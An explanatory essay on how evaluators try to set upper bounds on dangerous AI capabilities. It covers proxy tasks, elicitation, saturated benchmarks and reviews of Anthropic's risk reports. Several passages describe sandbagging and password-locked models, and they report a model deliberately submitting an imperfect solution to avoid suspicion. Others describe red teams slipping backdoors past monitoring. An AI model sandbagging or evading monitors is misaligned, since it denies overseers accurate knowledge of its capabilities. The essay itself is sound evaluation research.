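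Let H be the success rate that an attacker could reach with the model on a harmful task. Evaluators usually cannot test the harmful task itself, so they use an easier stand-in, called a proxy. Let P be the highest rate the attacker could reach on the proxy, and B the highest rate the evaluators reached on it. The argument is

H ≤ P ≤ B.

The first step holds if the proxy task is easier than causing the harm. The second holds if the evaluators elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attacker could, and if the model does not deliberately underperform. B must also be far enough below the threshold to allow for later improvements, as well as the statistical uncertainty in any finite test.

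If these four premises are independent, an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure of each can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true (0.9<sup>4</sup>). If a premise is false, the model may still lack the capability, but the argument no longer supports that conclusion.

### What kind of bound is possible

Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can establish upper bounds, while Redwood Research's definition of an evaluation includes an upper bound on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. For example, the measure could be how many backdoors (hidden flaws that let an attacker into a program) a model inserts into a company's code. As a proxy, evaluators give the model a set of programming problems, and a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts it to make its best attempts at slipping backdoors past the company's monitoring. The evaluators then use the results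 to make a conservative estimate of how many backdoors the model might insert in actual use.

This bound is much narrower than the one Barnett and Thiergart reject. It covers one deployment with fixed software and a known group of users. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably cannot bound what the whole research community might do with a freely available model.

The two sides mostly agree about misuse by people but disagree about models that act against their developers' wishes. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of such a model's abilities, and they see no way to show that anyone has done so. Redwood Research proposes replacing the untrusted model in the test with a version at least as dangerous, such as one that researchers have trained to attack as well as it can. Evaluators would then have to test whether the replacement is dangerous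 enough, which Redwood Research expects to be messy.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, go through the premises one at a time and judge whether a developer could justify each.

| Premise | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to the harm | Possible with expert help | Much harder |
| A model that fails the proxy cannot do the harm | Possible with expert help | No clear way |
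| Evaluators have elicited enough | Possible if they have tools that attackers lack | No clear way |
| Warning signs will appear well before the danger | Not at present | Not at present |

"Possible" here describes what evaluators could achieve with enough work. Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall short in both columns.

### A task easier than the harm

Failing a proxy task rules out a harm only if the harm requires the skill that the proxy tests. A model that cannot find its way around a small practice network is unlikely to take over a large, well-defended one by technical means, but it might still write an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password. Evaluators who test only the technical route have not shown that the model would fail at persuasion. Experts can list the routes that human attackers are likely to use, but a model acting alone might find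 one that nobody had listed, or do the harmful task in a way that humans would not and that doesn't require the tested skill.

Companies have also relied on tests that are harder than causing some of the harms they worry about. In 2025, OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities partly because they did not do well enough in professional-level hacking contests, although its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of the tasks in one such set. Failure in a professional contest is weak evidence that a model could not carry out the kind of attack that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026, which used only familiar weaknesses. Failing an easier test would be stronger evidence of safety, but models would also pass that test sooner.

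### Elicitation as good as the attacker's

For misuse by people, Redwood Research's second step only has to compare the evaluators' labour and skill with those of the people who might misuse the model. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use a model, and is probably more skilled. Evaluators can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow requests without refusing, and train it further on the dangerous task.

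Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it. Redwood Research thinks a large red team would still match lone attackers, since both can read the same published research on improving models. Hostile states are harder to match. They may have little use for a model less able than their own experts, but Barnett and Thiergart think even such a model could be worth a large investment if it let a state automate attacks on a new scale.

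Evaluators sometimes get lower scores from a model than other evaluators do, so they may also underestimate what attackers could get from it. In 2025, Anthropic reported scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the previous Sonnet. METR had already obtained 0.51 with the previous Sonnet. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, with one attempt per task. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Treated as an upper bound, the lower figure would have been too low by a factor of more than two in the first case and nearly five in the second.

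### A model that does not hold back

A helpful-only model can underperform even though it no longer refuses requests. It may have picked up a general reluctance to do harm, it may imitate how a person would do the task even though it could do better, or it may be sandbagging. Redwood Research argues that helpful-only training will remove a habit that shows up across many tasks, which a reluctance to do harm probably does. A model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tasks could keep doing so, because the training might never include those tasks.

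Developers can also look for evidence that a model is not sandbagging by checking whether it can work out how to sandbag at all, whether its scores fall suddenly below the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while passing hard ones. If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its low scores on them stand out, and if it sandbags on many, training is more likely to remove the behavior.

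When Redwood Research made this case, it thought that models could barely reason about deceiving an evaluator. That part of the evidence has since weakened, because a Claude Mythos model submitted a deliberately imperfect solution to avoid suspicion. The dilemma is also less of a problem for a model on tasks where nobody knows what score to expect. For instance, researchers have no firm idea how well a given model should be able to disguise its internal activity from a probe.

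### Training as a way to reveal ability

Developers can try to remove underperformance by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. They train the model to do well on some dangerous tasks and measure it on others. The method relies on the fact that teaching a model to stop holding back a skill it already has, such as hacking, takes much less training than teaching it that skill from nothing. Redwood Research compares this with training a model to stop refusing requests, which takes very few examples.

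In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested whether further training could recover a hidden ability. They first trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the ability fully without the password, and training on one hidden ability could bring out others, even some locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens the model's own attempts that score well, often worked too. Results were less reliable without high-quality examples.

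These experiments show that fine-tuning can undo one artificial kind of hiding. A model that learned to sandbag in ordinary training might use a different mechanism. Redwood Research thinks that tests on several different kinds of hiding would do much to answer this objection. A harder limit is that researchers can check only whether fine-tuning recovers abilities they have already seen, so the experiments give no information about an ability that nobody has managed to bring out.

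Fine-tuning can also fail to remove sandbagging. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, such as secretly cooperating with other models, that task has a 50 per cent chance of being in the test set. The training may then leave the sandbagging in place, and the model's failure will look like a real inability to do the task.

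The most serious gap is that people cannot provide examples of tasks beyond human ability, such as exploiting a kind of software flaw that nobody has discovered. Training on human demonstrations may even make a model worse at tasks it approaches differently from people. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to work like a person would lose the method of checking frequently.

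Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but somebody still has to recognise good work to reward it. Reinforcement learning also cannot strengthen a strategy the model never tries, and a sandbagging model could avoid its best strategies during training. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it carries it out competently, which helps only if people can think of the strategy.

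Training can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model, by teaching it an ability it did not have. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it is useless if it is far too high. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that misbehaves whenever it sees the date 2024. Developers could probably train even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to do this, so treating success after such training as a warning sign would make almost every model look dangerous.

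### A margin for later improvement

Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation at intervals because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add protections or withdraw it when the results become more concerning. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot recall them, so it needs a safety margin wide enough to cover all later improvements.

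Companies also use margins when deciding whether to keep training more capable models. They test for precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet predict how large the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability will be. A single advance in training might produce both, or the gap might close between one evaluation and the next. Margins also shrink fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, a model family with a quarter of the horizon that a company considers dangerous will reach that horizon in about seven months.

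The mathematical model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* shows how gaps in testing delay the warning. Let y be a system's true level of danger, y* the threshold and r(u) the sensitivity of the available tests at danger level u. The probability that testers have noticed the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from y* to y. If r is 0.5 at every level, a system that is two units past the threshold has a 63 per cent chance of having been caught. If no tests cover the first of those two units, the chance falls to 39 per cent. If no tests reach beyond the threshold at all, it is zero, however dangerous the system becomes.

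### What happens when a model passes the proxy

A model that fails an easier proxy task cannot do the harder one, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Passing therefore removes the reason for thinking that a model is not dangerous, but does not show that it is.

When a model saturates a suite of tests, meaning that it passes nearly all of them, the suite gives little evidence of what the model cannot do. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit was 60 hours because the model failed few tasks in the suite. The formula for time horizons shows why the limit is so high. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours, and b is 1, so that the odds of success equal the model's horizon divided by the length of the task. A model that completes 8 of 12 such tasks has odds of 2 to 1, which puts its horizon at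 32 hours. If it completes two more, the odds are 5 to 1 and the horizon is 80 hours, which is 2.5 times as long. If it completes all 12, the data provide no upper limit.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could do, and METR could not bound its capabilities with these tasks. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It gave three reasons: the results fitted the trend from earlier models, Anthropic had supplied a little further evidence, and the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more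 time, tests and information from Anthropic.

METR's own tests played a smaller part in its assessment of Mythos 5.1, which followed in September. METR (2026) relied mainly on earlier trends and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off.

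Evaluators can make the argument again by writing harder tasks, as METR did for its November update, but long tasks are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The tasks also take months to prepare, and models improve in the meantime. If the longest new tasks are four times as long as those the best model can complete, models will catch up in the same seven months.

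Companies have turned to evidence other than benchmarks. After Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out its next threshold for AI research, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. The researchers had seen the model do real work, evidence that no benchmark could provide. But they were judging their own employer's product, and METR's trial with programmers had already shown that skilled people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

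### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its February 2026 report rated the risk from models automating research, in AI or any other field, as "very low" for Opus 4.6 and any weaker model. The report drew on internal research tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this evidence was not public.

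METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, and its answer options were too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a no in its summary, and its argument did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but probably would not have done so on the report's evidence alone. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

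According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment through eight claims. The first, an upper bound, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, given the company's experience with earlier models and its own assessments. The report also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. Unlike an argument that rests on a single test result, this one can survive a mistake in one claim if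 another safeguard holds. However, Anthropic lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. Either error would weaken several claims at once.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's October assessment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

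Their agreement therefore depends on an upper bound on capability, which is the premise that saturated tests have made hardest to support. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

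### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's policy also has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about this speed-up. In the public version, Anthropic put it below a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

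Such a small difference from 2 means little when the measurement is so uncertain. METR's 11-week investigation estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

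On 10 November, five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on what it observed in current models. The policy allows either basis.

A rule that lets expected progress trigger action avoids much of the difficulty with upper bounds. A company that has to act only after it observes a model crossing a threshold can keep going for as long as its tests are too weak to detect the crossing. If expected progress is enough, the company can prepare before anyone can measure the crossing, and it doesn't have to settle whether the present figure is 1.9 or 2.1. But forecasts can be too high or too low. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody has a track record of predicting dangerous capabilities from evaluations,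 and that there may be too few generations of models to build one.

Outsiders cannot check this forecast either. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because details of how to speed up AI research could bring forward the danger the threshold is meant to warn of. But those details would also be valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so readers cannot tell how far safety or commercial interest motivated the redactions.

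### Conclusions without stated premises

Companies often publish test results without explaining how the results support their conclusion that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 gave results from four biology tests. OpenAI described one as close to saturation, and on the other three its models matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below its high-risk threshold, while warning that its models were on the cusp of reaching it. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology, based on unpublished red-teaming and six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Neither company stated what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

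The conclusions may have been right. Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, and novices in the 2025 biology trial did not get significantly further on the core tasks with AI models than without them. But a company that relies on laboratory work being harder needs to say so, because its argument then depends on how hard that work is for novices, and high test scores don't support that argument.

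In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that proposals for outside auditors are premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned to game them during training.

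In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to publish every assumption behind a claim of safety, with a justification for outside experts to review. They would allow exceptions, for example where publication would alert attackers to a new route of attack. If the justifications were inadequate, regulators could require development to stop, even if no test had found anything dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart believe that several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a strict version of the rule could halt most work on advanced models. Developers would object that this treats missing evidence of safety as evidence of danger.

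A milder rule is to add safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out a capability. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released with stronger safeguards because the model might have been able to help people make biological weapons. It released the less capable Sonnet 4 without them, saying that model was below the threshold. Anthropic published many of Sonnet 4's test results but mostly did not explain what the cut-off scores meant or which tests it had based its decision on.
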